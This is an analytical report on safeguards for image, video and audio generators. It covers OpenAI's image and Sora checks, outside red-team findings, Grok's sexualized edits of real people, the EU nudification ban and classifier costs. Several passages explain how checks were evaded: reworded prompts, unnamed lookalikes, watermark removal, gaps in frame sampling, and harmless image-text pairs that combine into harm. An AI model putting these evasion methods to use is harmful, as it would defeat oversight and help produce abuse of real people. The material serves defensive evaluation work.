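### Dangerous biology in pictures

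A labeled diagram can contain the same technical help as a written answer, without a text reply for a filter to check.

To test this risk, OpenAI wrote prompts asking Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins. It then had a bioweapons expert examine the results. In a limited number of cases, the expert found the pictures accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it would use for a model with "High" biological capability.

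OpenAI wrote a version of its biological-risk text policy specifically for images. The text policy needed adapting because a rule about step-by-step instructions doesn't settle how to treat a drawing of laboratory equipment with three labels, which could come from a school textbook or from something much more dangerous. The safety reasoning model applies the new policy to everything that goes into the generator and to the finished picture. Checking the inputs matters because a user could upload an existing diagram and ask the generator to correct or complete it.

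OpenAI tested this monitor on 772 images and reports that the monitor's recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its live text systems for biological risk. The card doesn't include the figures for images or text, so readers can't tell whether the monitor misses one dangerous image in 50 or one in five. The test was large enough for the figures to be useful. If all 772 images were harmful and the monitor caught 90 percent, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

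The precision claim is harder to interpret. OpenAI describes the 772 images as belonging to this risk category. If that means all of them were harmful, every flag would be correct and precision would be 100 percent, even if the monitor would often flag harmless images. To measure precision properly, OpenAI would have needed to also test the monitor on harmless biology images, such as textbook diagrams.

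OpenAI may be reluctant to give attackers any information about this biological monitor, but a single recall figure would reveal little about which images get through. OpenAI published results for its child sexual abuse image classifier, which is equally sensitive. Rodriguez and colleagues' argument for such openness also applies to the biological monitor, at least for outside experts who must judge whether the safeguard is adequate.

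Another layer of safeguards combines human reviewers with reasoning models that have strong biological knowledge to find patterns of misuse across conversations. OpenAI has added the image monitor's results to the signals used in this layer, and it suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

#### Answers drawn inside a picture

For Images 2.5, OpenAI also measured the image models' knowledge. It used existing tests of biological and cybersecurity ability, written for language models, and told the image models to draw a picture containing their working and a final answer. It graded only the final answer. Neither model, Sunburst or Flare, reached the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

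Reusing the questions lets evaluators directly compare an image model with a text model. But a wrong answer doesn't always show a lack of knowledge, because the model may have garbled a word or run out of room for its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish the scores, so it is unclear how far below the thresholds the models were.

This test also measures something different from the expert's review in April. A model could do badly on exam questions and still draw a diagram that helps a user, especially one who already knows what to ask for. OpenAI kept the "High" safeguards for biology despite the test results, which seems right.

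OpenAI also changed how it treated cybersecurity. In April, it saw no evidence of meaningful risk, reasoning that image models can't write and run code in a way that would help scale up attacks. By September, it was testing image models for cybersecurity risk. The later approach is more convincing because a person can copy code out of a picture and run it.

### Images 2.5 and 2.6

OpenAI also tested the safeguards for Sunburst and Flare with adversarial prompts, using Images 2.0 for comparison. A violating image reached the user in 1.09 percent of tests with Sunburst, 1.41 percent with Flare and 1.64 percent with Images 2.0. The table gives the results by category, in percent. The last column, which covers only Sunburst, shows how often the system blocked the request or the image.

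| Category | Shown, 2.0 | Shown, Flare | Shown, Sunburst | Blocked, Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.07 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 89.1 |
| Hate | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 11.9 |
| Violence and gore | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.64 | 16.3 |
| Extremism | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15.4 |
| Self-harm | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 22.3 |
| Political | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 9.2 |
| Abuse | 2.54 | 2.54 | 1.69 | 25.4 |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45 | 3.27 | 2.86 | 10.2 |
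| Other | 2.08 | 1.53 | 1.64 | 23.9 |
| All tests | 1.64 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 21.9 |

None of the differences shown in violating images is statistically significant, because the percentages come from very few images. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, so the fall from 2.56 percent to zero would be a single image. The sexual content percentages are consistent with 193 prompts, with four violating images from Images 2.0 and one from Sunburst. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven a quarter of the time or more.

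The new models may still be safer. OpenAI would need roughly 7,000 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 1.64 to 1.09 percent. A developer planning a similar comparison should work out how many prompts it needs before the test, because further improvements take more prompts to detect as safeguards get better.

There is better evidence that the new models make harmless images more often. Across all tests, the share of adversarial prompts that led to a safe image rose from 75.2 percent with Images 2.0 to 77.0 percent with Sunburst and 79.4 percent with Flare, and blocks fell accordingly. Both changes were statistically significant. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three might look significant by chance, but 12 were significant. As with thinking mode, the evidence of progress is clearer for what the model generates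 than for what gets past the safeguards.

Safety depends on blocking far more for sexual content than for any other category. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 10.4 percent of sexual prompts, compared with 90.4 percent of political ones. Some prompts were blocked before the generator ran, so we don't know what it would have drawn. A failure of the checks could still do the most damage in this category.

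The 2.5 results combine all blocks into one figure, so they don't show whether the new prompt check works better than the old text classifiers. The two cards also aren't directly comparable. Images 2.0 let through 0.87 percent in April's instant-mode test and 1.64 percent in September's, possibly because the prompts, the grader or the safeguards changed in between. Sunburst, the newer model, did slightly better than Images 2.0 in the only test that included both, but its 1.09 percent would look worse beside the April figure.

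A determined user can try repeatedly, so none of these rates gives the chance that such a user will fail. If each attempt had an independent 1.09 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 20 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who learns from each refusal may do considerably better. A single fabricated intimate picture of a real person is enough to cause harm, so the system also has to detect earlier failed attempts and act on the account.

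Images 2.6 followed on November 4, 2026. Its system card, which OpenAI says covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance, is the best starting point for developers using the new version. The most important change for safeguards is that Images 2.6 can make short GIF animations, so checking a single frame is no longer enough, as with video. Generation is also 50 percent faster, and Flare can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, so safety checks take up a larger share of the user's wait.

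### What other developers disclose

Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* compares OpenAI's model with Nano Banana 2, also known as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. OpenAI's system cards report how often policy-violating images get past the safeguards of a complete product, while Google has published information about a classifier that other developers can run themselves.

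That classifier, ShieldGemma 2, has 4 billion parameters and labels whether an image violates each of several policies. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, it handles both photographs and generated pictures, so a small developer could use it to check images from its own generator.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) criticizes earlier classifiers that give only a yes-or-no answer, with no threshold for developers to adjust. It also argues that general-purpose training data may not cover the difficult cases near the edge of a policy, and that developers should generate synthetic images for those cases. A developer with an image generator is well placed to do this.

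A classifier's recall depends on which pictures the generator makes, as the two modes of Images 2.0 show, and on which requests an earlier check has already removed. Its results therefore can't replace a test of the whole product. Someone choosing between OpenAI's and Google's generators would learn more by running the same prompts through both than by comparing the figures in these documents.

Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes the FLUX image models, has to rely more on safety training because anyone can download its open-weight models and run them without a prompt check or an image check. The company says targeted training reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent before release. It also says outside evaluations found less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities to serious risks in its FLUX.2 models as in other leading open-weight image models.

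These reductions are relative, so the remaining failure rate depends on the starting rate. A 90 percent reduction leaves a failure rate of 5 percent if the model started at 50 percent, and 0.5 percent if it started at 5 percent. The results for thinking mode are another reason for caution. If training mainly removes the blatant failures, a hosting company's moderation may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

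### Marking generated pictures

The last safeguards apply after a picture has left the product. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin that other software can read, to its images. Metadata is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot, so OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in the picture itself. Since Images 2.5, it has used Google DeepMind's SynthID for the watermark in ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers.

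A mark added by an image generator can help a newsroom or a social network identify a fabricated photograph of a politician, and may stop it from misleading more people. It does much less for someone in a fabricated intimate picture, who is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake. A picture without a mark isn't necessarily real, because it may come from a generator that doesn't add one.

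## Launching video generation and photo editing

A ten-second video at 30 frames a second contains 300 pictures and often a soundtrack, so a developer can't simply reuse the check it runs on a single image. Photo editing is difficult because the user supplies a picture of a real person and may need to type only a few words. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 and the photo editing in xAI's chatbot Grok both reached a mass audience in late 2025, and they went wrong in different ways.

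### What a video check has to cover

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on the prompt, any uploaded picture and the finished video, much like the layered checks OpenAI later used for images. The table lists each part of a video request, the check OpenAI described at launch, and an example of harm that could still get past it.

| Part | Sora 2's check | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|
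| Typed prompt | Text classifiers | Harm that appears only in the video |
| Uploaded picture | Image classifiers | A harmless picture put to a harmful use |
| Moving picture | Video frames and a written scene description | A brief passage, or a harmful order of events |
| Speech | Transcript | A threatening tone or an imitated voice |
| Other sounds | None described | Sounds that change the meaning of a scene |
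| Real people | Consent rules and a block on public figures | A lookalike whom the prompt never names |

#### Sampling frames

Models that analyze video usually receive only a sample of its frames, because processing all of them takes too much computing power. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that takes 16 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute video, one every eight seconds. If a violent passage begins one second after a sampled frame and lasts four seconds, it ends three seconds before the next sample. The model receives none of the passage's frames, though any viewer would notice it.

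The table extends the example to other numbers of frames, on the assumption that the harmful passage is equally likely to start at any point in the two minutes.

| Frames sampled | Gap between frames | Chance of missing 4 seconds | Chance of missing 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 seconds | 79% | 95% |
| 16 | 8 seconds | 52% | 88% |
| 31 | 4 seconds | 0% | 76% |
| 121 | 1 second | 0% | 0% |

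A developer should therefore decide the shortest harmful passage the check must catch, and keep the gap between sampled frames no longer than that. A fixed number of frames gives less protection as videos get longer. Short generated videos are easier to cover. Sora 2's videos lasted about ten seconds, so 16 frames would have left gaps of only two thirds of a second.

Sampling a harmful frame doesn't guarantee that the model will report it. Cao and colleagues inserted violent, criminal or pornographic clips into 200 ordinary videos and counted how often five open models failed to mention the harmful content. When a clip replaced four seconds of the video, the models omitted it 93 to 100 percent of the time. Even ShareGPT4Video, which selects key frames rather than evenly spaced ones, omitted it 98 percent of the time. Omission rates were 71 to 99 percent when the clip played in a corner throughout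 the video, and 76 to 100 percent when it lay transparently over the whole picture. In those two tests every sampled frame contained the harmful material, so sampling can't explain the omissions.

The researchers blame two later steps. Models compress each frame heavily, which can erase a small corner picture, and then give too much weight to language and too little to visual information. As evidence for the second step, they found that LLaVA-Video-7B's image encoder alone recognized more of the harmful videos than the full model did. The classifiers in Omni-UBench also caught fewer than half of the harmful videos that came without text or sound, even though they are built to judge content against a policy rather than describe it.

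#### A harmless picture and a harmless sentence

Many video generators let the user upload a picture as the first frame and describe what should happen next. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of photographs of two presidential candidates and a request to make them hug. A filter would allow either input alone, but together they produce a video of a political event that never happened.

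Their benchmark has 392 pairs of a starting picture and a text prompt, in ten categories of harm. GPT-4o scored frames from the resulting videos for harmfulness. Average scores ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for the open model CogVideoX. Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest score for video quality, 46.9, and CogVideoX the highest, 66.8. Gen-3 Turbo may therefore seem safer partly because it fails to produce the requested scene, much as some models seem safe with picture riddles because they misread them. The two commercial products tested, Gen-3 Turbo and Kling, also rejected some requests.

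Ma and colleagues report that filters reading only the text or only the picture failed 80 percent of the time across seven of the ten categories, and they conclude that single-modality filters aren't enough. That is right for cases like the hug, but not all of their material supports it. They acknowledge that in categories such as violence, the text or the picture typically has harmful implications of its own, and one of their sample prompts describes a stabbing. A text filter that passes such a prompt has missed harmful content in the text itself, so a better text filter might fix the problem.

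### Sora 2 at launch

OpenAI released Sora 2 by invitation on September 30, 2025, with an app for making and sharing videos. The company avoided some of the hardest checks by leaving features out. The launch version had no video-to-video generation, restricted uploads of images of photorealistic people, and blocked text prompts for public figures. Real people could appear only through "cameo", a feature that let them record their own likeness and control who could use it.

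A classifier cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented to the use of their likeness. With the cameo feature, OpenAI made consent a step in the product, so its filters didn't have to infer it from the image.

OpenAI tested the checks with thousands of adversarial prompts gathered by its outside testers. It ran the prompts through a version of the video model trained to comply with everything, then measured how many rule-breaking videos the live checks blocked and how many harmless ones they blocked by mistake.

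| Category | Violating videos blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

Publishing both columns makes this card more useful than OpenAI's later card for Images 2.0, which doesn't give a false-block rate. Self-harm had the fewest misses and the most mistaken blocks, which is the usual trade-off. The safeguards did better on sexual content with a real person's likeness than on other sexual content by both measures, so a stricter threshold alone can't explain the difference. The additional classifiers OpenAI applied to videos of real people may have helped.

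The harmless videos came from adversarial prompts, so they probably resembled violations more than ordinary videos do, and ordinary users may have had videos blocked by mistake less often. The blocking rates could overstate how well the filters work, because OpenAI used what it learned from its outside testers to tune the prompt filters and thresholds, and a filter tuned on one group's attacks will tend to do well against similar ones.

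The table also has no row for fraud or fabricated news. OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers can't easily detect some deceptive content. It relied partly on marking videos as AI-generated, with C2PA metadata and a visible moving watermark on downloads.

### What outside testers found

Two weeks after the launch, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested that weak point for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online (*OpenAI's Sora*, 2025). They used the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora had a rule against depicting them. Sora produced videos for 11 claims on the first attempt and for five more after the testers reworded the refused prompts up to twice. The total was 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, though with so few claims the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent.

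Most of the videos showed a news anchor reporting the false claim. Every frame of such a video can look harmless, so better vision would not help a safeguard block it. The safeguard would have to search the news to find out whether the event happened. A rule against realistic news broadcasts would be easier to enforce, but it would also block satire and fiction.

Sora's block on public figures mostly worked. Sora refused prompts that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On October 10, a prompt that described him without naming him produced a lookalike, but similar attempts on October 15 and 16 failed, as did descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. The lookalike suggests that the prompt check depended too much on names and that the check on the finished video didn't recognize the face.

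A free online tool removed Sora's watermark in about four minutes. Even with the watermark visible, three Sora videos that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views, and many viewers seemed to believe them.

OpenAI's checks also missed some content they were supposed to catch. In November, the campaign group Ekō used teenagers' accounts to make 22 harmful videos, including ones showing drug use, self-harm and school-shooting roleplay (*OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content*, 2025). The videos show that the stricter settings for minors had gaps, but Ekō didn't state in its announcement how many attempts failed, so we can't tell how large the gaps were. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, rated Sora 2 an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers.

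404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes an account on X that had posted dozens of such videos since mid-October. OpenAI's table implies that about one in 20 violating violent videos gets past the safeguards. If each attempt had that chance of success, making 24 videos would take roughly 490 attempts. It seems more likely that someone found a few wordings that worked repeatedly.

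### The end of Sora

By March 2026 OpenAI was loosening one of its launch restrictions. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (March 23, 2026) says users could upload pictures of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented. Videos made from these pictures faced stricter rules than videos made through cameo, by then called "characters", and pictures of children faced stricter rules still. An attestation is a much weaker safeguard than a cameo because it comes from the uploader rather than the person in the photograph.

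OpenAI had also added audio safeguards. It scanned transcripts of generated speech and blocked attempts to imitate living musicians or existing songs, but admitted that perfect protection was difficult.

One day later, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was closing Sora to free computing power and staff for other work, which left little time to learn how the new upload rule worked. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the last day of the service for outside developers. These accounts don't suggest that safety problems caused the closure. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back.

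A comparison of a revived Sora with a rival such as Google's Veo should include both rates in OpenAI's table, measured for each model on the same prompts.

### Grok's photo editing

According to The Independent, users of the social network X gained a feature on December 29, 2025, that let them alter real photographs with Grok. A user could reply to someone else's post, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly. Many people asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis.

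An ordinary holiday photograph is harmless, and so is a request to put the subject in a bikini if the subject is a cartoon character or the user. The harm came from applying that request to a real person who hadn't agreed. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95 percent were replies, and 97.5 percent of those replies were to somebody else's post. These figures include questions as well as picture requests, and picture requests made up at least a quarter of the posts. Still, the figures suggest that whether the person requesting an edit also posted the photograph is a useful signal, and neither a text filter nor an image classifier receives it.

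#### How many images

Use of Grok's image generation rose sharply after December 31, when Elon Musk, who controlled X and xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's X account over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Their New York Times article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, also reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

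| Estimate | Period | Images analyzed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | Dec 31 – Jan 8 | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualized women, about 1.8 million images |
| CCDH | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | 20,000 | 65% sexualized people of any age or sex, about 3 million images |

All three used AI models to classify the images. Bouchaud confirmed the proportions by hand on 100 images, and the Times reporters reviewed a selection of theirs. The gap between 41 and 65 percent is far too large to be sampling error. It probably comes mostly from different definitions. The Times counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the CCDH also counted men and children and included anyone in swimwear or underwear.

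The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group didn't examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether people had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million figure is therefore an estimate of all sexualized images, and the number of nonconsensual edits must be lower by an unknown amount, though even a small fraction of 3 million would mean a very large number of victims.

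#### What xAI changed

xAI gave little explanation. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post from Grok's account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. A chatbot's post is poor evidence of what the company's engineers had found. An X spokesperson emphasized users' responsibility, telling reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as TechSpot reported.

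X's first restriction, on January 8 or 9, limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images, but Futurism notes that paying users could still have Grok undress people in images. Grok's website also kept producing graphic sexual images for free.

On January 14, X added technical restrictions and announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the company also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual content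 in private.

X was also slow to remove the existing images. On January 15, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

### Missed content and permitted content

Grok's failures seem to have come more from the company not telling its system to block the content than from a filter's inability to detect it. Bouchaud classified the images with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model that any developer could have used to screen images before showing them to the public. About two weeks after the feature appeared, X stopped most bikini edits on its network, but it chose not to apply the same restriction to the app and website.

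xAI had also decided earlier to allow more sexual content than its competitors. It introduced a "Spicy Mode" for such material in August 2025. Permitting sexual pictures of invented adults is a defensible policy, but it removes the simplest safeguard, a block on all sexual output. The system must then work out whether the person is real, adult and willing, and it can't learn the last of these from the picture.

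Some of Grok's other output suggests that its text filters were missing or very weak. Bouchaud found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda made from requests that explicitly named the symbols, which a text filter could have caught without a multimodal classifier.

The leotards are harder to interpret. X may have written a rule that covered bikinis and deliberately allowed other swimwear, or its filter may have recognized only the most common requests. A developer can tell these causes apart in its own product by giving the classifier each harmful picture that got through, together with the written policy. If the classifier flags the picture, the likely fault is in the threshold or in where the check runs. If it doesn't, people should decide whether the policy prohibits the picture. Training the classifier on more examples is worthwhile only if the policy clearly does.

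Most of Sora's known failures were different, because OpenAI had rules against the content. The lookalike and the fabricated news got through because the checks didn't recognize him and had no way to detect that the news was false. More examples might help with the lookalike but probably not with the news.

### The EU ban

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations into Grok's images by late January 2026, and TechSpot also lists France, Australia and Brazil. The European Union changed its AI Act to ban nudification apps. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

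*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, which prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

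The ban covers general-purpose generators as well as apps built for undressing people. Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Consent must come from the person shown and apply to that particular image or video. A box in which the uploader vouches for someone else's consent, like Sora's in March, seems unlikely to be enough.

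It is less clear how much of Grok's output the ban would have covered, because many of the pictures showed women in bikinis and the ban's wording refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, not swimwear. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until the final guidelines appear, a developer that allows edits of real people would be safer blocking bikini pictures too.

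## What multimodal safeguards cost and how long they take

The EU's ban makes some safeguards a legal duty, but any developer adding a modality has to pay for its safeguards and fit them into the launch schedule. Before launch, the developer has to write the policy, get lawful access to harmful examples, label them and train a classifier. For as long as the product runs, every check uses computing power and adds delay, some harmless users have requests blocked, and people have to review at least part of what the system flags.

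### Costs before launch

Writing a policy takes mostly staff time, but a detailed policy can also make every later check more expensive. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested general models on checking videos for advertisers. The study turned each rule into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a video features alcohol. If a developer sends each question to the model separately, doubling the number of rules roughly doubles the cost.

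Developers can get examples of harmful content cheaply for most subjects, because researchers have published large collections. The exception is child sexual abuse material, for which most developers will do better to apply to use an existing classifier than to seek lawful access to examples.

In a study by Levi and colleagues, professional reviewers labeled 1,500 videos, watching up to a minute of each, at a cost of $974, or 65 cents a video. At that rate, three independent labels for each of 10,000 clips would cost about $19,500. These figures cover only the reviewers' hourly pay, and specialists who can judge a biology diagram would charge more.

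Training a small classifier needs little hardware by the standards of AI companies. Zhu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner-Omni on two servers with a total of 12 high-end Nvidia chips. Assuming training occupied all 12 for a week at $3 per chip per hour, it would have cost about $6,000. That estimate excludes preparing the 181,000 training examples, which took at least 362,000 model calls because larger models wrote the reasoning for each example and a judge model audited it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers much more cheaply, using about a twentieth as many examples, at most two passes through them, and a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

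Since training is this affordable, a developer with a poor classifier should probably spend its next dollar on clearer rules and better examples.

### Computing for every message

A model needs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token it processes, an approximation Cunningham and colleagues also use. The table applies this approximation to a message with 200 tokens of text and, for the multimodal checks, a picture that adds 1,000 tokens. It leaves out the image encoder and the policy text.

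| Check | Example | Calculations per message | Compared with text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small text filter | Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 0.24 trillion | 1 |
| Small multimodal classifier | GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 19 trillion | 80 |
| General model as judge | Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7 trillion | 30 |
| Very large general model as judge | MiMo-V2.5 | Up to 750 trillion | Up to 3,100 |

Qwen3-Omni-30B, the general model in the third row, needs fewer calculations than the small classifier, GuardReasoner-Omni, although it has four times as many parameters. It uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and it can answer in a word or two, while GuardReasoner-Omni writes out its reasoning. Qwen3-Omni-30B also had the better balanced score in Omni-UBench. It still needs enough memory for all its parameters, so it suits a busy service better than a small one. The figure for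 MiMo-V2.5 assumes that it uses all 311 billion parameters for each token, but many models of that size use only some of theirs.

Written reasoning also adds delay. Zhu and colleagues cut GuardReasoner-Omni's average output from about 280 tokens to 177, with no loss of accuracy, by training it with a penalty for length. Assuming the model generates 100 tokens a second, that shortens the wait for a verdict from 2.8 seconds to 1.8.

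Levi and colleagues used six models, all from 2024 or early 2025, to check the 1,500 videos, at a cost of between $25 and $459 per model. The two most expensive, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 11B, had the lowest F1 scores, at 0.87 and 0.86. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 0.91 for $28. Llama's cost came from the machine it ran on, priced at cloud rates, so a free open model can still be expensive to run.

Pictures and video accounted for more than 90 percent of the cost with every model, but they raised the F1 score by six points at most, and not at all for GPT-4o. In this test, 89 percent of the risky videos showed their risk in more than one modality, so the words often revealed it. Checking only the words therefore looks like good value for videos like these, but it would miss a harmful request that someone had deliberately hidden in a picture.

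#### The overhead of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic says its latest Constitutional Classifiers add roughly 1 percent to the computing needed for text, down from 23.7 percent for the first version.

Most of the saving in compute comes from the first check, which now needs almost none. An earlier two-step version screened all traffic with a small model that used about a third as much compute as the second model, and that first step still accounted for 77 percent of the total. The current version screens with a probe, which reuses the main model's internal activity. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second classifier, which accounts for nearly all the remaining compute.

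This evidence doesn't justify budgeting 1 percent for pictures or speech. If a probe sent 20 percent of picture messages to the second classifier because its scores for them were less certain, the overhead would rise to nearly 4 percent. The 1 percent figure also applies to classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same second classifier would add about 5 percent to the cost of running a model that is a fifth as expensive.

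The drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic. Their two-step version without a probe refused 0.036 percent, slightly less than the 0.05 percent refused by the system that uses the least compute.

### Transcribing a million calls

Suppose a developer wants to run its text filter on a million ten-minute voice calls. In May 2026, OpenAI listed live transcription at $0.017 a minute, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe* gives the same price for a newer model. If one audio stream carries both voices, the cost is:

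1,000,000 calls × 10 minutes × $0.017 = $170,000

Live transcription comes to 17 cents a call, but most developers could pay much less. A filter that waits until the caller finishes a turn doesn't need live transcription, and OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe* lists $0.0045 a minute for completed turns. This lowers the total to $45,000. If the voice model supplies the text of its own replies, the developer has to transcribe only the caller, which lowers the total to $22,500 if callers speak half the time. GPT-Live supplies transcripts of both sides, so a developer using it may not need a separate service.

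OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists voice sessions at $0.05 a minute, which comes to $500,000 for the same calls. Live transcription would add about a third to that cost at the full list price, or less than 5 percent with the cheapest option.

The developer pays mainly for transcribing the audio, and running the filter on the transcripts costs very little. At 150 words a minute, a ten-minute call with no pauses contains about 2,000 tokens. Levi and colleagues paid about 8 cents per million tokens of text for GPT-4o-mini, so reading all million transcripts once would cost around $150. Rereading the conversation so far after each of 40 turns would cost about $3,000.

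A check that receives the sound itself could also respond to tone and background noise. OpenAI charges $32 per million audio input tokens for GPT-Realtime-2 and counts ten tokens per second of user speech. Five minutes of speech per call would cost 9.6 cents, or $96,000 for a million calls, if the model processed each second once. A smaller classifier should cost less, so an audio check may be affordable for developers who would otherwise pay for live transcription.

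Delays also cost money, because OpenAI bills GPT-Live sessions by the second, including silence. A check that delayed 20 replies by two seconds each would add 40 seconds to a call. Over a million calls, that would add about $33,000, which is more than the cheapest transcription costs.

### Rare harm among 100 million pictures

For a large image product, the false alarms can cost more than the computing. Suppose users send 100 million messages with pictures every day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier with 90 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent then produces these daily results:

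- It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful messages and misses 1,000.
- It wrongly flags about 500,000 of the 99,990,000 harmless ones.
- Its precision is 9,000 in about 509,000, or 1.8 percent.

If a safeguard wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless pictures, a person who sends five harmless pictures a day would get a false flag about once every 40 days. That rate is fairly good compared with current models. MiMo-V2.5, the best model in Omni-UBench, flagged about 1 percent of harmless questions about pictures. At that rate, a service that receives 100 million harmless pictures a day would produce about a million false alarms daily.

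Having people review all these flags would cost too much. At ten seconds a picture, 509,000 flags would take about 1,400 hours, or a full working day for 177 people. Levi and colleagues also cite research on the psychological harm reviewers suffer from disturbing material.

A second, more expensive check on the flagged messages helps a great deal. Suppose it recognizes 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the harmless ones. The system now catches 8,550 harmful messages and wrongly flags about 10,000, so precision rises to 46 percent. Reviewing all the messages that are still flagged would take six or seven people.

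The 2 percent figure is optimistic, because the second check may well flag the same harmless pictures that the first flagged by mistake. MiMo-V2.5, for example, flagged 25 percent of harmless pictures that came with suspicious wording. The table compares both rates and includes a looser first check, with 98 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate.

| Setup | Sent to second check | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision |
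|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 0 | 9,000 | 500,000 | 1.8% |
| Second check, 2% false positives | 509,000 | 8,550 | 10,000 | 46% |
| Second check, 25% false positives | 509,000 | 8,550 | 125,000 | 6% |
| Looser first check, then second check with 2% | 5 million | 9,310 | 100,000 | 9% |

A second check can't recover harmful messages the first one missed, and it misses some itself. Loosening the first check makes up for these losses. In the last row, the system catches more harm than the first check alone did and produces a fifth as many false alarms, but it sends about ten times as many messages to the expensive model.

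The computing still stays manageable. If the second check takes 30 times as much computing as the first, running it on everything would take 26 times as much as the stricter two-step system and 12 times as much as the looser one.

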